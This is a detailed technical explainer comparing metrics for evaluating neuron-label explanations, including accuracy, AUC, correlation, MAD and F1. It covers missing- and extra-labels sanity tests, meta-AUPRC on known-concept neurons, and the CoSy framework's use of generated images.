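Top-and-random sampling can give away the answer in a similar way. In the data that OpenAI published with GPT-4's neuron labels, the five top-activating texts come first. Chen predicted activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere, which gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. (Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which favours it.)

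This doesn't prove that the language models took the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few fuzzing items where it gives the wrong answer. But a high score on such data is evidence for a label only if the score drops when the labels are shuffled. The random-label check can therefore expose faults in the test data even when the metric is sound.

Sanity checks can also randomise the unit instead of the label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports label scores above 0.7 for about 30% of the features in an autoencoder whose encoder was frozen at random values.

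### A label that fits half of the images

Accuracy fails even the random-label check. In the example with 10,000 images, the neuron is active on 100 pictures of birds in flight. A label that covers 100 random images will include about one of those pictures. It then wrongly includes 99 images and misses 99, but it agrees with the neuron on the other 9,802, so its accuracy is 0.98.

The label "sky" is wrong in a more interesting way. Suppose it applies to 5,000 of the images, including all 100 flying birds. It applies to every image that activates the neuron, but anyone using it to predict the neuron's activations would be wrong about 4,900 images.

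| Metric | 100 random images | "Sky" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MAD | 0 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.10 |

Recall and AUC both show that the random label is worthless, but recall gives "sky" a perfect score. AUC gives "sky" 0.75, the same as "gull in flight", even though the neuron activates on every image labeled "gull in flight" and on only one in fifty of those labeled "sky".

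Inverse AUC and MAD give "sky" almost the same score as a random label. But they barely penalize a label that is too narrow, scoring "gull in flight" at 0.997 and 0.995. A metric can therefore pass one check and fail another, so comparing correct labels only with random ones does not show that a metric can distinguish a good label from a nearly good one.

### Halving and doubling a correct label

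Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned these two kinds of error into a pair of tests. The *missing labels test* makes a correct label too narrow, and the *extra labels test* makes it too broad. Both work on the concept vector, so nobody has to think of a wrong label in words:

1. Take a neuron and the concept vector of its correct label, and compute the score.
2. For the missing labels test, change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half. For the extra labels test, keep every 1 and change some of the 0s to 1 at random, so that the expected number of 1s doubles. If the label applies to 100 of 10,000 images, each 0 changes with a probability of 100/9,900, or about 1%.
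3. Compute the score again, and check whether it has fallen by more than 0.001. To make this margin comparable, all metrics are first put on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this for many neurons, and record the share of neurons for which the score fell.

A metric passes if this share is above 90% on both tests. All drops larger than the margin count equally.

In the bird example, the missing labels test would on average turn "bird in flight" into "gull in flight", and the extra labels test would turn it into "bird".

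The researchers ran both tests in eight settings, two for each of four datasets:

- **ImageNet:** the output neurons of a vision transformer, and a hidden layer of a ResNet-50.
- **Places365** (photographs of scenes): the output neurons and a hidden layer of a ResNet-18.
- **CUB200** (photographs of birds, annotated with details such as wing colour): the concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model, and linear probes trained on the image model CLIP.
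- **OpenWebText** (text from web pages): the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens.

They also simulated ideal neurons, whose activations match the correct label exactly. These had activation frequencies of 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with 1,000 runs at each frequency.

### Which metrics pass

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell, averaged over the eight settings for real neurons and the five frequencies for simulated ones.

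| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
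| MAD | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 |

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both tests. Precision, inverse AUC and MAD fail the missing labels test, so they favour labels that are too narrow. Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC and top-and-random correlation fail the extra labels test and favour labels that are too broad. Accuracy and Spearman correlation fail both.

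A rate of 0% means that the score never falls, as with recall when a label gets broader.

A rate near 50% can mean that the score moves up or down at random. If a correct label covers some images that don't activate the neuron, deleting half of its positives removes about the same fraction of activating and non-activating images. Precision then stays the same on average but can rise or fall slightly by chance. For the simulated neurons, precision is exactly 1 before and after the deletion, so the rate is 0%.

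This randomness is a bigger problem when a program uses the metric to choose labels. If a narrow label has an even chance of scoring higher than the correct one, a program that tries ten different narrow labels will very probably find one that does.

The simulated rates of 60% have a different cause. Inverse AUC, for instance, fell by more than the margin in every run at the three higher activation frequencies and in no run at the two lower ones. At a frequency of 0.1%, it falls by only about 0.00025.

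Top-and-random correlation fails because its small sample usually contains none of the wrongly labelled images. At a frequency of 1%, adding extra labels lowered the score in only 22.6% of the simulated runs. This fits the earlier calculation that 25 random images have a 78% chance of including no perched bird.

### Common concepts hide the problem

Most of the failing metrics work well on common concepts. The bird dataset shows this best, because the concepts used from it each apply to at least 5% of its images, while a single ImageNet class applies to 0.1%. The next table again gives the percentage of neurons for which the score fell, this time for the output neurons of the ImageNet transformer and the concept neurons of the bird network.

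| Metric and test | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, extra labels | 24 | 100 |
| AUC, extra labels | 30 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC, missing labels | 21 | 100 |
| MAD, missing labels | 49 | 95 |
| Precision, missing labels | 46 | 38 |
| Recall, extra labels | 0 | 0 |

Only precision and recall, which each leave out one kind of error completely, do badly on the bird network here. The other four metrics become insensitive to an error only when the concept is rare.

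Researchers who tested a metric on a dataset like the bird one could therefore conclude that it works, and then use it on sparse-autoencoder features that are active on one input in a thousand. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argue that a metric should pass the sanity checks at every activation frequency, because nobody knows in advance how often a neuron is active.

### Do the results depend on the details of the tests?

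The margin of 0.001 is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the tests on the ImageNet transformer with margins of 0.0001 and 0.01.

| Metric and test | Margin 0.0001 | Margin 0.001 | Margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, extra labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F1, missing labels | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| Balanced accuracy, extra labels | 100 | 23 | 4 |
| AUC, extra labels | 85 | 29 | 12 |
| Inverse AUC, missing labels | 78 | 21 | 4 |
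| MAD, missing labels | 53 | 51 | 26 |

They conclude that the margin mostly doesn't change which metrics pass. This is true of the five metrics that pass, but balanced accuracy goes from a clear failure to a clear pass when the margin shrinks to 0.0001. For an ideal neuron with the frequency of a single ImageNet class, doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, which is less than the original margin but more than the smaller one.

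With a smaller margin, balanced accuracy would still fail, but only on rarer concepts. At a margin of 0.0001, for example, it would fail for any ideal neuron active on fewer than about one input in 5,000. F1 falls by a third at every frequency, so no sensible margin would make it fail on ideal neurons. The researchers therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which a metric passes if some fixed margin works for all frequencies. This is hard to apply because it requires a formula for the drop, and they derived one only for the metrics that use binary values.

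The rates for MAD hardly change between the two smaller margins. This suggests that MAD fails on these neurons mostly because it moves randomly in both directions, while balanced accuracy moves in the right direction but too little.

The researchers also tried smaller and larger changes to the labels, keeping a third or three quarters of the positives instead of half, or multiplying their number by 1.33 or 3 instead of 2. Correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in every case, and F1 fell for at least 92%. AUC fell for only 59% of neurons even when the number of positives was tripled, and inverse AUC fell for only 25% even when just a third of the positives were kept.

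### Real categories instead of random changes

The extra labels test adds random examples to a label, but real labelling mistakes are not random. A program that calls a spaniel neuron "dog" adds other dogs, not teapots and submarines. To see whether this matters, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests with categories from WordNet. For the extra labels test, they replaced the label of each of the transformer's 1,000 class neurons with the smallest broader category. For the missing labels test, they used 400 neurons they had constructed for broader categories and replaced each label with its largest subcategory.

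| Metric and test | Random change | WordNet category |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, extra labels | 100 | 99.6 |
| F1, extra labels | 100 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy, extra labels | 0 | 64.5 |
| AUC, extra labels | 17.5 | 52.1 |
| F1, missing labels | 97.4 | 91.8 |
| Inverse AUC, missing labels | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| MAD, missing labels | 58.4 | 51.6 |

The paper calls the two sets of results essentially identical. The same metrics pass in both, but balanced accuracy and AUC do much better with the real categories. This is probably because a random change only doubles the label's size, while the smallest WordNet category above a class can contain many other classes and so adds many more false positives. Even with the real categories, the failing metrics miss about a third to a half of the errors.

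This comparison uses only output neurons, which the network was trained to keep inactive on related classes. A hidden neuron that responds strongly to spaniels may also respond weakly to other dogs, which would make "dog" a partly correct label. It would then be less clear whether "spaniel" or "dog" should score higher.

The same uncertainty affects the two settings with hidden layers, where nobody knows the correct labels. The researchers used the label with the highest IoU for each neuron. This probably doesn't favour IoU and F1 much, because their formulas show that halving any label that covers at least one activating input lowers both scores on average. Doubling the label lowers F1 on average unless the neuron's activation frequency outside the label is more than half of the F1 score, which is unlikely for a rare concept. Since the formulas already predict these drops, the results for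 hidden layers mainly confirm the formulas and add little evidence about hidden neurons in particular.

### Failures within single settings

The averages over eight settings hide a bad result in one of them. On the output neurons of the Places365 network, halving the label lowered F1 and IoU for only 56.77% of the neurons, and AUPRC for 84.44%. According to the study's project page, a metric must reach 90% in every setting to pass, so these three fail and only correlation and cosine similarity pass.

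The activation threshold is the most likely cause. The researchers tuned it separately for each metric in the settings with known labels, and a very high threshold makes F1 behave like precision. Suppose a neuron counts as active on only four images, and its correct label covers 100 images including those four. F1 is then 0.077. After halving, the label covers about 50 images. If two of the four active images remain, F1 barely changes, to 0.074, but it rises to 0.111 if three remain and falls to 0.037 if only one does. Whether F1 falls therefore depends on chance, as it does for precision, which fell for 48% of the neurons in this setting.

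Results from the hidden layer of the same network support this explanation. The researchers fixed the threshold there so that the top 0.5% of activations counted as active, and F1 fell for 99.8% of the neurons. So the formula for F1 seems sound, but F1 can still fail with a badly chosen threshold. Correlation, which needs no threshold, fell for more than 97% of neurons in every setting on both tests.

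### Borderline and combined metrics

Two metrics gave mixed results. The first is *weighted pointwise mutual information* (WPMI). The labelling method CLIP-Dissect uses a version of it to choose labels. For each activating input, WPMI adds the logarithm of the concept value and then subtracts λ times the logarithm of the label's average concept value over the whole dataset. The subtraction favours labels that apply to few inputs, and the user chooses λ to set the strength of this preference.

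WPMI passed every simulated test. On real neurons, extra labels lowered its score for almost all neurons in three settings, but for none in three others. The researchers attribute this to the parameters. If λ is too small, the score depends almost entirely on whether the label covers the activating inputs, as recall does. They advise against WPMI because it is hard to choose the parameters well without already knowing the right labels.

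Inverse AUPRC has trouble only with very common concepts. When a simulated neuron was active on 49.9% of inputs, the drop after doubling the label was about equal to the margin, so the drop counted in only 47.7% of runs. At all lower frequencies, it counted in every run. Among the real settings, inverse AUPRC did worst on the linear probes for the bird dataset, where extra labels lowered the score for 74% of the probes.

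Many failing metrics have opposite weaknesses, so the researchers also tried combining them in a harmonic mean. The combination of AUC and inverse AUC passed all the simulated tests. On real neurons, it passed both tests for the ImageNet transformer but narrowly failed in the hidden layer of the ResNet-50, where missing labels lowered the score for only 89% of neurons. The combination of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed in both networks.

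In the bird example, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC is 0.86 for both "gull in flight" and "bird", and 0.61 for "sky". This is clearly better than either score alone, although 0.61 is still high for a label that is wrong for 98% of the images it covers. Combining two metrics with the same weakness doesn't help. The mean of recall and AUC, for example, still failed the extra labels test.

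### Why passing is not enough

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argue that a metric that fails the tests should not be used on its own, but that passing does not guarantee that a metric is good. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests easily even though it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Correlation can also pass both tests and still rank a wrong label above the correct one. In the dog example, the artefact on one teapot picture gave "teapot" a higher correlation than "dog". Correlation passes both tests on this neuron because halving the label "dog" lowers its correlation from 0.07 to about 0.05, and doubling it at random almost always lowers it too. The tests only compare a correct label with narrower and broader versions of it, so they can't detect an unrelated label that scores higher.

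## Tests on neurons whose concept is known

A test has to score each neuron against many labels to catch an unrelated label that scores higher than the correct one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng did this in a second test, using output neurons and trained concept detectors, whose correct labels are known. They scored every neuron against every label in a set, more than a million pairs according to the study's project page.

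Nearly all of these pairs are wrong. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 labels, only 1,000 of the 1,000,000 pairs are correct. A good metric should give the correct pairs the highest scores, and the researchers use AUPRC to measure how well a metric does this. They call the result *meta-AUPRC* because it evaluates a metric instead of a label.

Meta-AUPRC is computed from a single list of the neuron-label pairs for all neurons, sorted from highest to lowest score. For each correct pair, take the share of pairs up to and including it that are correct; meta-AUPRC is the average of these shares. For example, three neurons and three labels give nine pairs. If the correct pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, one wrong pair scores 0.5 and the other wrong pairs score below 0.4, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. With 1,000 labels, random scores would give about 0.001.

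### The ten settings

| Units | Number | Source of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Output neurons of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 1,000 | Dataset labels; SigLIP |
| The same, plus constructed neurons for 400 broader categories | 1,400 | Dataset labels; SigLIP |
| Output neurons of a ResNet-18 (Places365) | 365 | Dataset labels; SigLIP |
| Concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model (CUB200 birds) | 112 | Dataset labels |
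| Linear probes on CLIP (CUB200 birds) | 112 | Dataset labels |
| Output neurons of GPT-2 small for common tokens | 500 | The text itself |
| Output neurons of GPT-2 XL for common tokens | 500 | The text itself |

A row with two sources counts as two settings.

The researchers tuned activation thresholds and other parameters on a random 5% of the neurons in each setting and tested on the remaining 95%. Correlation has nothing to tune, so this step helps only the other scores, and it wouldn't be possible on hidden neurons, which have no known labels. In the bird settings, however, 5% is only about five neurons, so the thresholds there may be poor.

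### Results with and without broader categories

The table shows the average meta-AUPRC over all ten settings. It then shows the results for the ImageNet transformer with dataset labels, first for classes alone and then with the broader categories added.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | Classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
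| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Correlation was the only metric to rank in the top three in every setting. Its lead was largest on the linear probes, where it reached 0.468, compared with 0.407 for cosine similarity and 0.108 for recall. The probes are less accurate than the bottleneck model's concept neurons (89.8% against 96.8%), so even the "correct" label describes them only roughly.

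When the only concepts are classes, the test is too easy to separate the metrics. Each ImageNet image has one class label, so a wrong class covers none of the images that the right one covers. Several metrics have the same score, 0.9989, which is what a metric would get by ranking all but one of the 950 correct pairs at the top. Only Spearman correlation fails, because, as explained earlier, it depends mostly on the order of irrelevant images.

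The broader categories make the test much harder. When one label contains another, an explanation can also be wrong by being too broad, like "dog" for the cocker spaniel neuron, or too narrow, like "cocker spaniel" for the dog neuron.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has 5,000 dogs, 50 of them cocker spaniels, and the spaniel neuron is active on exactly those 50. The correct label, "cocker spaniel", then has a recall of 1, but so do "dog", "mammal" and "animal". Recall has a meta-AUPRC of 0.083, the value it would have if every correct pair were tied with eleven wrong ones.

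The AUC here is 0.95 for "dog" and 1 for the correct label, "cocker spaniel", but small errors by the network can reverse the order. If 6 of the 50 images that activate the neuron show other breeds, "cocker spaniel" falls to 0.94 and "dog" stays at 0.95. Correlation separates the labels much more widely in the same case, at about 0.88 for "cocker spaniel" and 0.09 for "dog".

### Why MAD falls so far

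MAD's preference for narrow labels, which also appeared in the test with real subcategories, partly explains its drop from 0.999 to 0.187. The preference for broad labels can't explain the drop, because MAD gives broad labels low scores.

But much of the drop probably comes from pooling the pairs. Suppose the spaniel neuron has an average activation of 0.6 on cocker spaniels, because the network often confuses them with other breeds, while the dog neuron averages 0.95 on every breed. If both are inactive on everything else, the raw MADs are:

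| Neuron | Label | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "dog" (correct) | 0.95 |
| Dog | "cocker spaniel" (too narrow) | 0.86 |
| Cocker spaniel | "cocker spaniel" (correct) | 0.60 |
| Cocker spaniel | "dog" (too broad) | 0.006 |

MAD gives the correct label the highest score for both neurons. But in the pooled list, the wrong pair scoring 0.86 ranks above the correct pair scoring 0.60, which lowers meta-AUPRC.

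The published results suggest that this happens often. Replacing a class label with the smallest broader category lowered MAD for every class neuron tested, and larger categories should usually lower it further. MAD also separated the classes almost perfectly. The right label would therefore probably get the highest MAD for nearly all of the class neurons, which make up about 71% of the neurons in this setting. That is far more than a reader would expect from a score of 0.187.

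Pooling may also explain why inverse AUPRC had a meta-AUPRC of only 0.113, even though it scored the correct label above the smallest broader category for 99.4% of the class neurons, and above the largest subcategory for all of the broader-category neurons. Very broad labels could also contribute to the low score, since the chance level of inverse AUPRC rises with the share of images a label covers.

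Pooling scores across neurons is a fair test if the score will be used to keep only labels above a fixed cut-off. That use requires scores that are comparable across neurons, which raw MAD doesn't provide. Choosing among labels for a single neuron doesn't require this, and ranking the labels separately for each neuron would measure how well a metric picks between them.

MAD's low average also depends heavily on the two settings that include broader categories. Without them, MAD averages 0.83, behind only correlation (0.89), cosine similarity (0.88) and AUPRC (0.85).

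### What this means for CoSy's version of MAD

The test used raw MAD. Kopf and colleagues use a version that removes differences in scale between neurons but gives higher scores to labels for rarely active ones. A perfect label scores 31.6 for a neuron that is active 0.1% of the time and 3 for one that is active 10% of the time.

These differences would probably raise meta-AUPRC in the pooled test, possibly far above 0.187, because the correct labels of the rarely active class neurons would rank above the narrow labels of the dog neuron. But this increase would come from the rarity of the classes. With fixed controls, "cocker spaniel" and "dog" would both score about 3 for an ideal dog neuron, so the score still wouldn't distinguish a category from its subcategories. The result for raw MAD is therefore weak evidence about CoSy's version, and a good result for CoSy's version in the same test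 wouldn't be enough to show that it is a good score.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for labelling vision neurons, handles the problem of scale by normalising each neuron's mean activation on images generated from its label. A neuron with a high mean on these images may respond just as strongly to other images, so the paper also reports inverse AUC and a correlation based on SigLIP.

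### Why precision does well

Precision averages 0.804, almost as much as F1, even though it failed the missing labels test. One reason is that the ImageNet classes, the Places365 scenes and the GPT-2 tokens don't contain one another, so labels that are too narrow, which precision fails to detect, can hardly occur in those settings.

Precision also reached 0.859 with the broader categories, and the threshold may have helped. If the top 0.1% of activations count as active, the dog neuron is active on only 50 of the 5,000 dogs, so "dog" has a precision of 0.01. Each breed also has a precision of about 0.01, unless the 50 images are concentrated in a few breeds. These narrow labels therefore score far below the correct labels of the class neurons, which can have a precision near 1.

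Precision still doesn't identify the right label for the dog neuron in this example. This failure has little effect on meta-AUPRC because the class neurons supply most of the correct pairs. In the test with real subcategories, narrowing the label lowered precision for only 44% of the broader neurons. Pooling therefore probably makes precision look better than it is and MAD look worse than it is.

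Inverse AUC also benefits because the test counts only the order of the scores. For an ideal neuron that responds to five breeds, or 250 images, a label that covers just one breed has an inverse AUC of 0.998. The correct label scores 1 and so ranks first, but errors in the concept vector would probably erase such a small gap. With SigLIP's labels, inverse AUC's result on the test falls from 0.812 to 0.544.

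### When SigLIP supplies the labels

Dataset labels are rarely available for an arbitrary text label, so the settings with SigLIP are closer to how people use these metrics.

| Metric | ImageNet classes | Classes and broader categories | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.867 |
| Correlation | 0.974 | 0.703 | 0.833 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.973 | 0.695 | 0.830 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.948 | 0.699 | 0.792 |
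| Precision | 0.964 | 0.643 | 0.777 |
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.693 | 0.721 |
| MAD | 0.972 | 0.127 | 0.832 |
| Recall | 0.864 | 0.576 | 0.762 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.845 | 0.544 | 0.688 |

AUPRC leads in all three. (The paper's list of settings gives dataset labels for the linear probes, but the heading of its results table gives SigLIP. If the heading is right, there is a fourth SigLIP setting, and correlation leads there.)

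A likely reason is that AUPRC uses only the order of SigLIP's probabilities. Uneven probabilities for images that all show the concept, as in the earlier example with small birds and clearly visible ones, can lower correlation without affecting AUPRC. They can also lower F1, because any probability below 0.5 is rounded to 0.

When the broader categories are included, recall does much better with SigLIP's labels (0.576) than with dataset labels (0.083). This is surprising, because SigLIP's labels are less accurate. Perhaps SigLIP often gives "animal" a probability below 0.5 for a photograph of a spaniel, so that "animal" no longer has perfect recall for the spaniel neuron. If so, errors in the concept vector are hiding a weakness of the metric.

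The scores of combined metrics also depend on the source of the labels. With dataset labels and the broader categories, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC reached 0.898, better than either alone and behind only correlation and cosine similarity. With SigLIP it reached 0.655, below AUC alone. The harmonic mean of recall and inverse AUC fell from 0.889 with dataset labels to 0.008 with SigLIP. The mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy fell less, from 0.889 to 0.704.

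### Output neurons and hidden neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng warn against relying too much on this comparison, because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. For example, the researchers took the output neurons' activations after the final softmax or sigmoid function, which confines them to values between 0 and 1, and a well-trained classifier's outputs are near 0 on most images. This favors cosine similarity, which came second here but would have difficulty ranking as high on neurons with a high average activation.

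Training also pushes each output neuron towards a single concept, but a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no label in the set is fully correct. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues did use hidden neurons from a ResNet-50, and took the ImageNet class or broader category with the highest correlation as each neuron's true concept. This was reasonable for testing how to estimate correlation cheaply, but it can't show whether correlation finds better labels than another metric, because the study used correlation to choose the true concepts.

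### Later evidence

There seems to be no independent replication of the full comparison. The closest test, from work on language models, is in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). It uses 80 synthetic features, each with a rule that sets a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. Each feature has a correct explanation and a wrong one that swaps the high and middle levels but covers the same inputs. The DAME score was higher for the correct explanation on all 80 features, and a score based on a few levels of activation was higher for it on 67. Scores based on yes-or-no judgements, including fuzzing, were higher for it on at most 22.

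This test compares two explanations of the same feature, so pooling can't affect the result. It supports the view that thresholding discards useful information, but the test case was designed to depend on activation strength. The test doesn't include labels that are too broad or too narrow.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked instead at how far a score on a limited probing dataset can differ from its true value. For *n* images and a label that applies to a share ρ of them, they give these bounds, which hold with probability 1 − δ:

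accuracy: √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

inverse AUC: √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the error in accuracy is at most 0.014. The limit for inverse AUC is 0.43 if the label applies to one image in a thousand. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. Accuracy also had the smallest error of the five metrics in simulations with 1,000 random datasets, both for a concept present in 5% of images and for one present in 0.1%.

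By this standard, accuracy is the best of the five, but it averaged only 0.722 in the known-concept test. These results are compatible because accuracy for a rare concept is easy to estimate precisely but is weak evidence about the label.

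## Scores computed on generated images

The tests on known concepts used datasets whose images people had labelled, but many methods for labelling neurons produce free text. If a method labels a neuron "spider web", there may be no dataset that records which of its images show one. SigLIP can estimate this for existing images, but that helps little if the dataset contains hardly any spider webs. Researchers can instead generate pictures of spider webs with a text-to-image model and assume that each picture shows one.

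CoSy, the framework by Kopf and colleagues, does this for vision neurons in three steps:

1. It inserts the label into a prompt, by default "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) then makes 50 images.
2. The network under study processes these images and a set of control images, usually the validation set of the dataset that the network learned from.
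3. CoSy compares the activations on the two sets using inverse AUC and its own version of MAD.

Generating the images, the first step, takes the most computing time. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three graphics processors to generate images for three labels. At that rate, 1,000 labels would take almost three days.

Generated images can also separate things that usually appear together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature whose top images nearly all show a spider, so several methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But images generated from those labels didn't activate it strongly, while images of a spider web did. Spiders and webs are hard to tell apart as explanations in a dataset where most webs contain a spider.

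### Can generated images replace photographs?

Kopf and colleagues first checked how closely generated images resemble real ones. They took 50 random ImageNet classes and 50 scenes from Places365, and tried five prompts with two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. The table gives the average cosine similarity between generated images and photographs of the same class, computed on embeddings from the image model CLIP.

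| Prompt | SDXL, ImageNet | Stable Cascade, ImageNet | SDXL, Places365 | Stable Cascade, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a ..." | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of ..." | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of ..." | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of ..." | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of ..." | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Prompts for paintings are clearly worse than the others, which are nearly equal. Kopf and colleagues chose SDXL with the close-up prompt for networks trained on ImageNet, and with "photo of" for networks trained on scenes.

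The close-up prompt also makes the images more alike. SDXL images of the same ImageNet class have an average pairwise similarity of 0.89 with this prompt and 0.84 with "photo of". Because the images vary less, a set of 50 provides less information about how the neuron responds to the concept in general.

A score computed on generated images can depend on what the generator tends to produce as well as on the label, especially when the label is broad. Kopf and colleagues started from the classes "ladybug" and "pug", moved up through broader WordNet categories as far as "entity", and generated 50 images for each category. The images for broader categories were no more varied. If this holds beyond these two examples, CoSy tests a broad label on only a few typical cases. Suppose a neuron is active only on birds in flight. If the generator produces 50 perched birds for the label "bird", the label's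 inverse AUC is close to 0, but if it produces 50 flying birds, the score is almost perfect.

In a second check, Kopf and colleagues tested whether networks respond to generated images as they do to photographs. For 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers, they compared activations on generated images and photographs of the neuron's class. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more, but the difference was less than one standard deviation, and the researchers concluded that it doesn't affect the framework.

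This is reassuring for output neurons, which are trained to recognise a class in many kinds of picture. A hidden neuron could still respond to something that generated images have in common. For example, a neuron that detects blurred backgrounds might be active on nearly every close-up that SDXL generates, so almost any label would score well. Scoring a few random labels for the same neuron would reveal this.

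Kopf and colleagues also repeated the image generation with ten random seeds for six classes. The average inverse AUC was above 0.99 for each class, and the standard deviation was at most 0.004. But these labels were correct, and their scores were too close to perfect to vary much. The score of a mediocre label for a hidden neuron might vary more.

### The benchmark

Kopf and colleagues then compared methods on hidden neurons, which have no known correct labels. Besides CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, they tested MILAN, which uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of image regions. They drew 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The candidate labels for CLIP-Dissect were the 20,000 most common English words and the dataset's class names, while INVERT was limited to single concepts from the dataset's labels.

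| Network (training data) | MILAN, inverse AUC | MILAN, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, inverse AUC | CLIP-Dissect, MAD | INVERT, inverse AUC | INVERT, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 3.85 | 0.93 | 3.23 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | −0.08 | 0.95 | 4.98 | 0.96 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 4.59 | 0.73 | 2.70 |
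| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 2.52 | 0.85 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 3.73 | 0.94 | 3.54 |

The two scores give different winners for both ResNet50s and the DenseNet161. For the ResNet18, the methods tie on inverse AUC but CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD. The scores give the same winner only for the two transformers, INVERT for one and CLIP-Dissect for the other.

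Such disagreements are possible because inverse AUC levels off as activations rise, while MAD keeps increasing. Suppose a neuron's activations on the controls follow a normal distribution. If every image generated from label A has an activation two standard deviations above the mean, A has an inverse AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 2. If 80% of the images for label B are four standard deviations above the mean and the rest are at the mean, B has an inverse AUC of 0.90 and a MAD of 3.2. Label A's images activate the neuron more reliably, but most of label B's images activate it more strongly. Nobody seems to have checked whether INVERT's and CLIP-Dissect's labels differ in this way.

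MILAN scored close to chance. Its labels included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a good explanation should still be easy to understand. Their argument is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could be the right label for some neurons, and they might then score low only because the generator drew the label poorly.

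FALCON appears only in a separate comparison on different layers of the ResNet18. This method crops the most active regions of a neuron's top images, matches them with captions from the web, and removes concepts that also fit weakly activating images. Its filters limit it to 27 neurons in the three layers where it works, so Kopf and colleagues switched them off and used 50 random neurons per layer. FALCON's inverse AUC was then about 0.5. It wasn't designed for this test, but on the 27 neurons it can explain with its filters on, its MAD was also lower than that of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

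In that comparison, scores were generally lower in earlier layers. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, but the methods mostly labeled them as more complex things. The labels may well be bad, but SDXL might also be poor at drawing a simple pattern without putting it on an object.

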